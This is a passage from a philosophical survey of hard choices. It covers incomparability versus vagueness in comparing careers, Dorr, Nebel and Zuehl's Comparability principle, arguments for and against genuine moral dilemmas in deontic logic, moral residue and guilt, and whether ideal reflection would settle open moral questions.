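Vagueness can explain this. Suppose two law careers are in the borderline zone, one paying $90,000 and the other $100,000. Every precisification of "better than music" that applies to the $90,000 career also applies to the $100,000 one, and some apply only to the $100,000 one. So in a sense the better-paid career comes closer to being better than music. Broome calls the principle behind this "greatervaluation". He once thought it was true in general, but Henrik Andersson and Chang convinced him otherwise. For example, colours that are all determinately red can still differ in how red they are, and those differences can't come from the vagueness of "red". He now uses greatervaluation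 only to explain how vagueness can produce degrees.

If there is a gap, though, every career in it is determinately not better than music and determinately not worse. A raise of $10,000 makes no difference to how law compares with music as long as law stays in the gap. Broome finds this odd, and thinks the gap also prevents believers in hard cases from giving the best account of certain pairs of successive choices.

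He calls the argument inconclusive and allows that degrees might come from somewhere else. One possible source is a career's distance from the edge of the gap. If law would need another $30,000 to be better than music, a raise of $10,000 leaves it needing only $20,000. A believer in hard cases can say that the raise brings law closer to music's level in this sense, even though law is still determinately not better. Measuring this distance gets complicated when careers differ in more than salary, but Broome's intuition doesn't seem to require anything more.

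### Does the word "better" need an answer?

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl agree with Broome's conclusion, but they don't rely on any version of the collapsing principle. They argue that hard cases would break the logic of comparative words. We know some of this logic without knowing what the words mean. If someone says that John is "glofer" than Mary and that Mary is glofer than Fred, we can tell that John is glofer than Fred. Dorr and colleagues think that the following principle, which they call Comparability, is just as much a part of the logic:

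*If each of two things is at least as F as itself, one of them is at least as F as the other.*

The opening condition excludes silly comparisons. The square root of two isn't as tall as anything, including itself, so Comparability doesn't require it to be taller than the Eiffel Tower, shorter than it or the same height. But every career is at least as good a career as itself, so Comparability implies that, of any two careers, either one is better or they are equally good.

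One of their arguments starts from how people reason with "not as". If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Raz has to say that law isn't as good as music for Nina and that music isn't as good as law, which sounds like a contradiction. People don't reason this way with "part of". My carburettor is not part of your computer, but nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor.

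A believer in incomparability could answer that people who say one thing is "not as good as" another take for granted that the two are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this idea by putting the comparison in an "if" clause, where speakers usually still take the same things for granted. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But a teacher can say "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" without seeming to assume that the papers are comparable. The teacher might say it because Taylor's earlier marks were too low, and have no view on whether good writing can make up for inaccuracy.

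### The boundary of "good"

Another inference is harder to reject. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, if one career is good and another isn't, the good one is better. Dorr and colleagues call the general principle Strong Monotonicity. It doesn't imply Comparability by itself, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts the usual examples of incomparable careers.

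Suppose, as Raz thinks, that Nina's music career M is incomparable both with the law career L and with L+, the same law career with an extra $500. Suppose also that L+ is a good career and L is not. M is either good or not good. If M is good, it is better than L. If it isn't, L+ is better than M. Either way, M is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the first supposition. So if M is incomparable with both, L and L+ are either both good or both not good.

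The same reasoning applies to every other pair of law careers that differ by $500, as long as some career is incomparable with both. People who find Nina's case convincing should expect to find one for each pair. But then the line between good careers and the rest can't fall anywhere, so either all careers are good, however badly paid, or none are.

One reply is that incomparability disappears at the boundary of "good", so that no career is incomparable with careers on both sides of it. Dorr and colleagues object that this is ad hoc, because law and music differ in the same ways near the boundary as they do everywhere else. Incomparability would also have to disappear at the boundaries of "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", because parallel inferences seem just as valid for those terms.

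The other way out is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Gustafsson had already rejected it for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability when combined with other assumptions about value. Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025, first published in 2024) responds to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value.

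Someone who believes in incomparable careers can at least consistently reject the principle that a good career is always better than one that isn't good. In a simple model, careers have scores out of ten for pay and for pleasure. One career is better than another only if it scores higher on one and no lower on the other, and a career is good if it scores at least five on both. A career with fives on both is then good and one with four for pay and nine for pleasure isn't, but the first isn't better than the second, because it scores lower for pleasure. A weaker principle that Dorr and colleagues also accept, that anything at least as good as a good career is itself good, still holds in this model. So a believer in incomparability can say that people accept the stronger principle because they confuse it with the weaker one, or because they generalise from the many cases in which the good thing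 is clearly better.

Dorr and colleagues would reply that this isn't how anyone uses the word "good". They think it is obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good, and a model in which it isn't better does sound strange when described that way. Still, many claims that sound obvious near a vague boundary turn out to be false. It sounds obvious that one cent can't turn a career that isn't good into a good one, but Dorr and colleagues keep standard logic, so they have to deny that some such claim is true. Their principle isn't about tiny differences, so it doesn't look like a typical sorites premise, but they can't expect an opponent to accept it just because it is obvious.

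Someone might also conclude that English is a poor guide to value. Raz could introduce a technical relation that one career has to another if every reasonable way of weighing pay against pleasure ranks it higher. That relation would leave many careers unranked, whether or not "better" ranks them all. Dorr and colleagues don't object to introducing such relations, but they point out that the original questions would remain, including Nina's question about which career would be better for her in the ordinary sense of the word.

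### Five hundred dollars again

If hard cases don't exist, something must be wrong with the small-improvement argument. Nicolas Espinoza objected in 2008 that we can't use the argument to distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because people would make the same judgements about Nina's careers if "better" were merely vague. As a toy model, suppose we make "better career" exact by choosing the law salary at which law and Nina's place in the orchestra are equally good, and only three salaries are admissible: $80,000, $90,000 and $110,000. L pays $90,000 and L+ pays $90,500.

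| Sentence | Level at $80,000 | Level at $90,000 | Level at $110,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L is better than M | true | false | false | neither |
| M is better than L | false | false | true | neither |
| L and M are equally good | false | true | false | neither |
| L is neither better nor worse than M | false | true | false | neither |
| L+ is better than L | true | true | true | determinately true |
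| L+ is not better than M | false | false | true | neither |
| The last three sentences are all true | false | false | false | determinately false |
| L is better, M is better, or they are equally good | true | true | true | determinately true |

The fourth, fifth and sixth sentences are the premises of the small-improvement argument about Nina. They are never true together, but none of them is determinately false, so it isn't surprising that people accept each one. Dorr and colleagues explain the argument's appeal in essentially this way. They compare Nina's judgements with the remark that George Costanza is "not bald, but he is also not not bald". Read literally, the remark is a contradiction, but people who say it mean that he is neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald. Similarly, someone who says that neither career is better may mean only that neither is determinately better.

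Dorr and colleagues find some support for this in how philosophers describe their examples. Philosophers rarely assert outright that neither of two things is better. Parfit wrote that we "might claim" it, and Chang supposes that we "rationally judge" it. But philosophers hedge about most things, so the hedging is weak evidence. A better point is that the small-improvement argument seems to prove too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee should read their writing samples. It would be silly to object that teaching just one more class would have made one candidate's CV better than the other's. In everyday talk, "equally good" is loose enough to allow small differences. Nina's judgement that L is neither better nor worse than M may be loose in the same way, whereas the claim that $500 makes L+ better than L requires more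 precision.

### Is a hard comparison like a borderline case?

Chang rejects this view. In a later essay, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she argues that they are not. She had earlier argued that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases like Herbert's baldness, that a coin toss can't settle them, and that people can really disagree about them.

Dorr and colleagues answer with a series of careers that starts with a wonderful career in law. Next comes a career in music that seems neither better nor worse, then a career in law that is slightly worse than the first but seems neither better nor worse than the music career. The series keeps alternating in this way down to a miserable career in law. For any two neighbours, people are inclined to deny that the first is a good career and the second isn't. But if all these denials are true, the miserable career is good, because the wonderful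 one is. So at least one of the denials must be false, and this is the pattern that a vague word produces in a sorites series.

They then ask whether Chang's signs can distinguish these denials from the comparisons that prompted them. Denying that the law career is good and its musical neighbour isn't feels no different from denying that either is better. Nobody could decide where good careers stop by tossing a coin, and people seem to disagree about that as seriously as they disagree about which career is better. If Chang's signs are present where the source is plainly vagueness, they can't show that hard comparisons have a different source.

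This fits what the surgeon's case suggested, that some vague questions can't be settled by tossing a coin. But it only removes an objection to Broome's view and doesn't establish it, because some comparisons could be determinately hard even if "incomparable" is a vague word. In *Vague Comparisons* (2016), Constantinescu tried to give Broome's account more positive support by clarifying what it means for a comparison to be vague. Elson also accepts Broome's conclusion, although he did more than anyone to refute the principle Broome first used to argue for it.

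### If one career is better but neither is the better one

If we remove the $90,000 column from the table, no admissible way of making "better career" exact puts L and M level. On every precisification, one career or the other is then better. So on Broome's view it is determinately true that one of them is better, but not determinately true that law is better or that music is. If Nina asks which is better, there is no determinately correct answer.

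Raz and Chang leave less open than Broome in this respect. They both hold that the question "Which career is better?" has a determinately correct answer, "Neither". Broome treats the case as ordinary vagueness, so on his view the question has no determinate answer.

How indeterminate Nina's question is depends on what vagueness is. Dorr and colleagues assume only that standard logic applies to vague words, which they say is compatible with several theories, including Fine's supervaluationism and Williamson's epistemicism. If Williamson is right, the question still has a correct answer, though Nina can't know it. If Fine is right, no answer is determinately correct. In other work, Dorr and colleagues use Comparability to argue that there is almost always exactly one thing a person ought to do. A supervaluationist could accept that this is true of Nina and still hold that neither "she ought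 to become a lawyer" nor "she ought to join the orchestra" is determinately true.

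## The view that some conflicts leave no right choice

Nobody thinks Nina does anything wrong by becoming a lawyer or joining the orchestra. In some hard choices, though, each option seems wrong because it breaks a duty. The student in Sartre's example had lost his brother in the German offensive of 1940. He wanted to avenge his brother and fight forces he regarded as evil, so he thought he ought to join the Free French. But he lived with his mother and was her only consolation, so he also thought he ought to stay. Staying would certainly help one person, whereas leaving might help a whole country or achieve nothing.

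The student's case is a genuine dilemma only if he ought to do both things and neither duty cancels the other, but it can be explained in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people blame uncertainty about the consequences. They think the student ought to fight if he knew he would make a real difference to defeating the Germans, and ought to stay if he knew he would make hardly any. Or the values may be too different to compare, so neither duty is stronger. Broome treats the student's choice, like Nina's, as one where it is vague which option is better.

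None of this helps with a second case. Identical twins, Leo and Max, are drowning, and a rescuer can reach either of them but not both. They are equally close and equally likely to survive, and she knows this. She isn't missing a fact, because whatever she might learn about Leo would be true of Max too. The values don't differ in kind, because there is one child's life on each side. Vagueness isn't the problem, because the two rescues are equally good however "better" is made precise. Ranking moral rules by importance doesn't help, because the same rule supports both rescues and a rule can't override itself. The remaining question is whether she ought to save Leo and also ought to save Max, or only ought to save one or the other.

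### Duties that survive the choice

In an influential essay, *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between desires. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs can't both be true gives one up and has no reason to miss it, but someone who has to choose between two things she wants may go on wanting the other. Williams thought duties are like desires in this respect. If the student joins the Free French, he will regret leaving his mother, because his choice doesn't show that his duty to her was a mistake. Fives (2024) objects that Williams still needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

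Williams didn't think such conflicts make morality illogical. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen 2011) explains that Williams set aside people whose principles clash in every conceivable world, such as a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and ought to go foxhunting. He was interested in conflicts that arise from the facts. In Greek legend, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to satisfy a goddess who is delaying his expedition against Troy. It looks as if he both ought and ought not to kill her. Williams redescribes the case so that Agamemnon ought to further the expedition and ought not to kill his daughter, and the goddess makes it impossible to do both.

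Ruth Barcan Marcus turned this thought into a definition in 1980, proposing that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The rule that you should save drowning people is consistent by this definition, because there could be a world in which no two people ever drown at once. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who has two patients equally in need and can save only one. Marcus thinks the doctor ought to save each of them, and Greenspan agrees that the doctor's problem isn't mere uncertainty about which to save.

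This answers the charge that dilemmas could come only from a self-contradictory morality, but it doesn't help the doctor. Defence lawyers face a similar problem, because they must keep their clients' secrets and be candid with the court, and the two duties conflict when a client commits perjury. Knowing that there is a possible world without perjury doesn't help a lawyer in that position.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that a conflict of requirements is a dilemma when neither requirement overrides the other. On this view, the case of the twins is clearly a dilemma, since neither twin has the stronger claim. But one can accept that neither requirement is overridden and still deny that the rescuer ought, all things considered, to save each twin. Brink (1994) takes this position in *Moral conflict and its structure*, holding that there can be insoluble conflicts but no dilemmas.

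The disagreement is partly about how much the word "wrong" implies. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, counts a situation as a dilemma only if anything the agent does would be an appropriate ground for condemnation, blame or guilt. By this standard, the twins' case is a dilemma only if a woman who swims out and saves Leo has given people grounds to blame her for Max's death. It is much harder to believe that she has than to believe that neither twin had a stronger claim than the other.

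Lisa Tessman thinks a dilemma can arise even when one duty clearly outweighs the other. In *Moral Failure: On the Impossible Demands of Morality* (2015), she distinguishes negotiable from non-negotiable requirements. If you break a promise to have lunch with a friend because someone needs your help, you can make it up to your friend, so the requirement is negotiable and your decision to help cancels it. A non-negotiable requirement protects something that nothing can replace. In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), an interview on the Blog of the APA, Tessman said that such a requirement stays in effect even when another overrides it, and that you then "simply fail to fulfill it".

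In a reply to critics of the book *Moral Failure*, Tessman (2016) describes a mother whose partner manipulated her into having a child, abuses her, and leaves all the care to her. She can meet the child's needs only by sacrificing some of her own. Tessman thinks the mother's best decision may well be to put herself first, but that she would still fail the child by doing so. The partner treats her very unfairly, but that isn't the child's fault and doesn't make the child need her any less.

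Tessman's main evidence is what people intuitively feel they must do, especially for those they love. If a father can't protect his daughter and concludes that he is therefore not required to, he has treated leaving her unprotected as something he could consider. Tessman thinks this would show that he lacks a certain kind of love.

One difficulty is that people's sense of what is non-negotiable can change. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Moral Failure*, Tessman herself raises this problem. The review considers a conflict between basic health care for all and prolonging lives with expensive technology. If people came to see each new treatment as something nobody should have to go without, unavoidable failures would increase, although nobody would be behaving any worse.

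### From two duties to a contradiction

Critics have argued that dilemmas are impossible because any dilemma, together with two ordinary principles, implies a contradiction. Let O(L) mean that the rescuer ought to save Leo, O(M) that she ought to save Max, and C(L & M) that she can save both. The sign ¬ means "it is not the case that".

1. O(L). She ought to save Leo.
2. O(M). She ought to save Max.
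3. ¬C(L & M). She can't save both.
4. If O(L) and O(M), then O(L & M). This is an instance of *agglomeration*, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.
5. If O(L & M), then C(L & M). This is an instance of "ought implies can".
6. O(L & M). She ought to save both. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
7. ¬O(L & M). It is not the case that she ought to save both. (From 3 and 5.)

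Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The first three lines state the dilemma, so anyone who accepts the dilemma has to reject line 4 or line 5.

Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration. Williams would say that nobody who understands the rescuer's situation thinks she ought to save both twins, only that she ought to save each. He pointed out that "can" works the same way. She can save Leo and she can save Max, but it doesn't follow that she can save both.

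The problem with rejecting agglomeration is that people use it all the time. Beirlaen borrows an example from John Horty. The laws of Smith's country oblige him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Because he is a pacifist, he ought not to fight. Obviously, he ought to perform alternative service, but to reach this conclusion we need agglomeration to combine his two duties into a duty to fight or serve *and* not to fight. Beirlaen's solution is to combine duties only when it is possible to fulfil both. This preserves the inference about Smith, who can fulfil both of his duties, but blocks line 4, because the rescuer can't.

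E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can" instead. Sinnott-Armstrong argued against that principle with cases that aren't dilemmas. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend at six, but at five he goes to see a film on the other side of town. Soon he can't keep his promise. If "ought" implied "can", going to the film would have ended his duty to keep it. This is a good reason to doubt the principle in its simplest form. But the man's inability is his own fault, whereas the rescuer never had a chance to save both twins. A defender of the principle can say that the man did wrong at five, when he could still have kept his promise.

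Tessman also rejects "ought implies can", so she can accept line 6 and say that the rescuer ought to do the impossible. When Eva Kittay asked why she hadn't rejected agglomeration instead, Tessman answered that her own intuitions count against "ought implies can". But she doesn't think the principle is worthless. In her view, people construct morality, partly by trusting some of their intuitions, and the result needn't be consistent, so it can include both "ought implies can" and the judgement that someone ought to do what she can't. A moral realist can't say this as easily, because two contradictory claims can't both describe the facts.

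### A contradiction without "ought implies can"

Another derivation starts from the same three claims but uses two different principles. One is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The other, called inheritance, is that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily brings about another, then you ought to do the other as well.

1. O(L). She ought to save Leo.
2. O(M). She ought to save Max.
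3. If she saves Max, she necessarily doesn't save Leo. (Because she can't save both.)
4. If O(M), then O(¬L). (From 3, by inheritance.)
5. O(¬L). She ought not to save Leo. (From 2 and 4.)
6. ¬O(¬L). It is not the case that she ought not to save Leo. (From 1, because nothing obligatory is forbidden.)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. The Stanford entry considers this the better argument against dilemmas, because its principles are more plausibly true by definition. It suggests that philosophers may have concentrated on the other argument because of Williams's influence. Brink also thinks that some paradoxes have more secure foundations than the one that uses agglomeration.

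Few defenders of dilemmas want to reject the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, remarked that a logic of obligation without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. The principle also follows from two others that seem obvious, namely that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that an act is permissible if and only if it isn't forbidden.

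So defenders usually reject inheritance. Even apart from dilemmas, it has some strange results. If you ought to bandage an injured man, inheritance wrongly implies that someone ought to be injured, because you can't bandage an injured man unless there is one. In the rescuer's case too, it is natural to say that she ought to save Max and that leaving Leo is only an unavoidable result of doing so, not a further duty. But people rely on inheritance whenever they work out what a duty involves. If a surgeon ought to be at the hospital by noon, and can't be there unless she leaves now, she ought to leave now. A defender of dilemmas has to explain why that inference is good and the one at line 4 isn't.

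Beirlaen's restricted form of agglomeration also causes trouble if we keep inheritance. Suppose the rescuer ought to save Leo. Saving Leo entails either saving Leo or stealing Max's watch, so by inheritance she ought to do one or the other. She also ought to save Max. She can fulfil both of these duties by saving Max and stealing his watch, so Beirlaen's rule lets us combine them. But she can't save both twins, so she can fulfil the combined duty only by stealing the watch. By inheritance again, she ought to steal it.

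Beirlaen's own version of inheritance avoids this, because it covers only what follows by pure logic. Logic alone doesn't rule out saving both twins, so the last step fails, and line 4 of the derivation fails for the same reason. Someone who accepts both of Beirlaen's rules can therefore believe in the twin dilemma without contradiction. But logic alone also doesn't rule out reaching the hospital by noon without leaving now, so anyone who takes this view will need another explanation of the surgeon's duty.

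J. Holbo suggested more radically in 2002 that the principles of the logic of obligation hold only in ideal worlds. In our world, they would merely be good advice to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

### A duty to save one or the other

People who deny that there are dilemmas need to say what the rescuer ought to do. Pointing to the contradictions isn't enough, since the other side will take the case of the twins as a counterexample to one of the principles.

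Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain tacit conditions. If the rule about rescue applies only when you aren't already saving someone else who needs you just as much, the rescuer who saves Leo doesn't break it. Donagan allowed one exception to his denial of dilemmas. Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises creates a dilemma through his own wrongdoing, and Donagan didn't think this revealed a deep flaw in moral theory. But the two derivations apply equally to conflicting promises and drowning twins, whoever is at fault. So anyone who makes this exception has to reject one of the principles too, and can't use the contradictions against other dilemmas.

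Earl Conee argued in 1982 that a dilemma would make some obligatory act forbidden, which he considered absurd. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, examines Conee's 1989 argument. Roughly, an act is obligatory only if you must do it to act morally, and that is true only if you do it in all the morally best lives you could lead from now on. The rescuer saves Leo in some of her best lives and Max in others, so neither rescue is obligatory.

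Vallentyne objects that morality may not require people to lead the best lives they can. Conee had noticed this and was willing to say "good enough" instead. Vallentyne replies that if this means good enough compared with the alternatives, some life always qualifies and Conee's argument works. But if it means meeting a fixed standard, such as never breaking a promise, a person who has made conflicting promises may have no such life open to her. Most defenders of dilemmas believe in fixed standards, so the argument won't persuade them. Vallentyne concludes that logic can't settle whether morality always leaves something permissible, because that depends on which moral norms are correct.

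On Conee's argument, the rescuer's duty may be to save one twin or the other, since she does that in all her best lives. Michael Zimmerman and Brink both give this kind of answer. It isn't ad hoc, because it fits how most people judge other cases. If you can afford to give a useful amount to only one charity, hardly anyone thinks you fail morally because several others deserved the money. Few people would say that someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers does wrong whichever she saves.

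A single duty to save somebody may seem to leave out what the rescuer owes to each twin, since she wrongs both Leo and Max if she does nothing. Conditional duties could account for this. She ought to save Leo unless she saves Max, and Max unless she saves Leo. If she saves neither, she breaks both duties, and if she saves one, she breaks neither. This describes the case at least as well as saying that she ought to save each, and it doesn't require anyone to give up a principle of logic.

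The answer works less well for Sophie, who must choose which of her children the guard will kill. She takes part in condemning a child, whereas the rescuer only fails to reach Max. Philosophers distinguish obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which every act is forbidden. The Stanford entry counts Sophie's case as a prohibition dilemma and the student's, if it is a dilemma at all, as an obligation dilemma. If it is wrong to condemn your daughter and wrong to condemn your son, it doesn't seem to follow that you may condemn one of them.

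Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. His later paper explains why by distinguishing two senses of "obligatory". An act is obligatory in the strong sense if it is permissible and none of its alternatives is, so two incompatible acts can't both be strongly obligatory. An act is obligatory in the weak sense if none of its alternatives is permissible, whether or not the act itself is. If everything Sophie can do is forbidden, then everything she can do is also weakly obligatory. This sounds odd, but it isn't a contradiction. If a club forbade its members ever to break a promise, a member who had made two conflicting promises would have no option that the rules permitted.

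Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist can answer that Sophie may name one of her children because both will die if she refuses to choose. That is a moral claim, and the logic of "ought" doesn't show whether it is true.

### Is guilt evidence of a broken duty?

Many people believe in dilemmas because of how someone like Sophie would feel afterwards. Whichever child she saved, she would feel terrible guilt, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. Philosophers call such feelings "moral residue". According to the argument from residue, guilt would be appropriate whatever she did, and guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so she would do wrong whatever she did.

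McConnell, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), and Conee objected that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Everyone agrees that Sophie should feel something painful, but it might be regret, which doesn't involve believing that she has done wrong. Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she won't think that she has acted wrongly. Since regret can be as strong as guilt, we can't tell from how much Sophie suffers which she ought to feel. We would first have to know whether she did wrong.

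The claim that only wrongdoers should feel guilty is also doubtful. McConnell describes Bill, who is driving safely and has the right of way when a seven-year-old boy on a sledge slides under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him coming and has done nothing wrong, but he feels something like guilt, and most people would understand. If he calmly said that it wasn't his fault and that he owed the parents no apology, he would be right about the fault, but we would still find him disturbing. So although we would be disturbed if Sophie felt no guilt, that doesn't show that she broke a duty.

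Apologies and attempts to make amends are no better as evidence. W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down. In Simon Blackburn's example, which doesn't even involve a conflict of duties, a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda may still go and encourage Belinda.

Some psychologists think that moral emotions are largely automatic. If so, people will tend to feel guilty whenever they do something that is normally wrong, even if they have good reason to do it. Sophie and the student would then probably feel guilty whether or not they faced dilemmas, so their guilt is weaker evidence that they did. This doesn't show that their guilt is a mistake.

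Tessman says that blame and guilt are "not exactly right" for a failure that nobody could have avoided, and that she feels a pained recognition of having failed instead. Her case therefore doesn't rest on guilt. She also distinguishes what is to be done from what it is right to do. She thinks the best available act may be awful, and she wants moral philosophers to be able to say so, because otherwise people may feel righteous about having done their best. But someone who denies that there are dilemmas can say so too. The medic can know that what she did to the soldier was terrible without believing that she failed in a duty.

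### Two verdicts or none

A moral theory can fail to guide people either by recommending incompatible acts or by recommending nothing. Thomas Hill calls the second kind of failure a "gap". If it is unsettled whether the father in the park may look away for 35 seconds, there is a gap, because neither "yes" nor "no" is determinately correct.

If the twins are a genuine dilemma, it is determinately true that the rescuer ought to save Leo and determinately true that she ought to save Max. If those who deny that there are genuine dilemmas are right, neither of these is true, but it is determinately true that she ought to save one or the other. On either view, every question about what she ought to do has an answer, but she could know all the answers and still have to decide which twin to swim to. Sartre's student is in the same position only if neither of his duties is stronger. If it is vague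 which is stronger, what he ought to do is also unsettled.

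## Whether ideal reflection would close the gaps

Suppose Sartre's student could find out everything about the war and his mother, and could think for as long as he needed without making a mistake. If all he lacked was a fact about the consequences, he would then know what to do. But if neither option is better, or if he really has both duties, knowing more may only make him surer of that.

To see which gaps would remain, we can imagine improving a person's moral reflection in three steps. First, she gets full information, meaning all the non-moral facts, as in Firth's description of an ideal observer. If she were given the moral facts too, she would know any hidden boundary by stipulation. Next, she gets a perfect language in Barnes's sense, one that is exact wherever reality is exact. Finally, her judgements and principles become fully coherent, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. For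 each explanation of the gaps, the table lists what would still be open for her after each step if that explanation were correct.

| Source of the gap | Full information | Plus a perfect language | Plus full coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown boundary | where the boundary is | which exact property is permissibility | the same, unless her theory has no vague boundaries |
| Unsettled meaning | whether the word applies | what to do | what to do, unless she adopts a cut-off |
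| Ontic vagueness | whether the act is permissible | the same | the same |
| Incomparability or parity | which option to choose, though she knows that neither is better | the same | the same, unless a commitment adds a reason |
| Genuine dilemma | which duty to break | the same | the same, unless she gives up one of her judgements |

### From facts to exact words

Suppose there is a hidden boundary, and taking the arm becomes permissible at exactly 1,000 lives saved. A surgeon with full information knows how many people she could save and how everyone uses the word "permissible". If Hawthorne is right, she still can't work out the boundary. She can define one exact word for acts that save at least 999 people and another for acts that save at least 1,000, but she won't know which of them matches "permissible". Making her judgements coherent wouldn't reveal the boundary either, because both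 cut-offs fit her judgements about the clear cases. It would help only if it led her to a theory with no vague boundaries, such as one that always requires as much pleasure as possible.

If the gap is in the meaning of "permissible", a fully informed surgeon would know that usage doesn't settle whether she may take the arm to save 500 people. She could replace the word with "permissible-100", "permissible-1,000" and "permissible-10,000", one for each admissible cut-off, in lives saved, from the earlier example. Taking the arm to save 500 people is permissible-100 but not permissible-1,000 or permissible-10,000. Every sentence in her new language is true or false, but she still has to decide whether to operate. If she asks which of the three words she should follow, she is asking her old question again. Replacing "should" with exact words as well would only give her three answers to choose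 from. She could adopt one cut-off as her rule and make all her other principles fit it, but either of the other two would have been just as coherent.

If morality itself is vague, nothing in the table would close the gaps, because by Barnes's test this kind of vagueness would remain even for an omniscient speaker of a perfect language. Anyone who insisted on an exact threshold would be claiming more precision than morality has. Constantinescu cites Aristotle's advice to look for only as much precision in each subject as its nature allows.

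The wish for a coherent theory can make this advice hard to follow. Schoenfield's example is a dispute between Larry Temkin and Alastair Norcross. Temkin claims that there can be a series of lives, A to Y, in which each is better than the next and yet Y is better than A. Norcross replies that some property would have to explain why A is worse than Y, and that there would be a first life in the series without that property. If moral vagueness is ontic, Schoenfield says, it isn't clear that there would be a first such life.

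Nina's case doesn't depend on missing facts. If Raz or Chang is right, she can know everything about law and music, describe both exactly, and know that neither is better. If Broome is right, "better" is vague, and she is in the same position as the surgeon. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) notes that economists often define rational preferences as both transitive and complete, so that a rational person can rank any two options. If coherence includes completeness, Nina has to rank her careers, but this requirement doesn't tell her how. She prefers the better-paid law career, L+, to the original one, L. Ties aside, she could coherently rank music above both, between them or below both.

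The rescuer already knows everything relevant about Leo and Max, and more precise language would not distinguish their claims on her. By Marcus's definition, her two duties are consistent because she could fulfil both in some possible world. If she also accepts agglomeration and "ought implies can", she has to give up either one of these principles or the judgement that she ought to save each twin. Rawls's procedure allows both kinds of revision, so two careful reasoners could start from the same conflict and end up disagreeing about whether it was a dilemma.

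### Agreeing that a question is open

Russ Shafer-Landau wrote in 1994, in a passage Constantinescu quotes, that even idealised agents may not converge on a single best evaluation if there is "no uniquely correct assessment awaiting discovery". But Dougherty notes that the same paper raises the awkward question of why ideal judges wouldn't simply agree that the case is vague.

In many cases, ideal judges would probably agree that a question is unsettled. For example, two of them could agree on this after reaching no verdict on whether 500 lives are enough to justify taking the arm. Parfit thought that ordinary people too might often stop disagreeing about whether an act is wrong if they no longer assumed that it must be either wrong or not wrong. So reflection can end with a firm belief that the original question has no answer, and with nothing more to find out.

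Agreement therefore doesn't show that a question is determinate, and even agreement on a verdict might not show this. Firth's observer is a normal person apart from the listed improvements, and normal people differ in how cautious they are. If a panel of cautious judges all said that 500 lives are too few, but a bolder judge could have said the opposite without error, the panel's agreement would reflect the judges' shared temperament.

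Disagreement between ideal judges also doesn't show that there is no answer. *An Alternative to Relativism* calls a disagreement "deep" if it would persist between people who were fully informed and had no epistemic shortcomings. It argues that someone who takes moral judgements to be beliefs can accept that deep disagreements exist without becoming a relativist. An epistemicist could also accept this, and would add that one of the judges is wrong.

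### Where the open questions stop

Suppose the two judges try to list every number of lives for which the amputation question is open. They include 500 and leave out one and a billion, but 95 is harder to place. If 100 is the lowest admissible cut-off, it is determinately true that 95 lives aren't enough. If 90 is also admissible, it is unsettled whether 95 are enough. But it may be unsettled whether 90 is admissible, and therefore whether 95 belongs on the list.

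Philosophers write D*p* for "it is determinately true that *p*". If *p* is borderline, neither D*p* nor D¬*p* is true. It can also be borderline whether *p* is determinately true, in which case neither DD*p* nor D¬D*p* is true. If the claim that 95 lives aren't enough is borderline in this second way, the judges can't determinately say that 95 belongs on the list or that it doesn't.

This gives Shafer-Landau part of an answer to his own question. If we ask a judge about one life, then two, then three, she will say "not enough" at first, but she can't go on saying it all the way to a billion. She might stop at 83, while an equally good judge stops at 91. Each stopped at an exact number, but neither need have made a mistake. So ideal judges may agree that 500 is borderline and still disagree about which other numbers are.

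Philosophers who think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion must accept that some exact number of lives is the largest that is determinately too few, which is hardly easier to believe in than an exact threshold for permissibility. Epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness as more ignorance. On Williamson's view, a judge can know that 95 lives aren't enough without being in a position to know that she knows it, so she can't always tell where her knowledge ends.

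### Comparing lives from the inside

We assumed that Nina knew everything about both of her careers, but it is not obvious that anyone could. This is a problem for philosophers who define a person's good by what she would want if she were fully informed.

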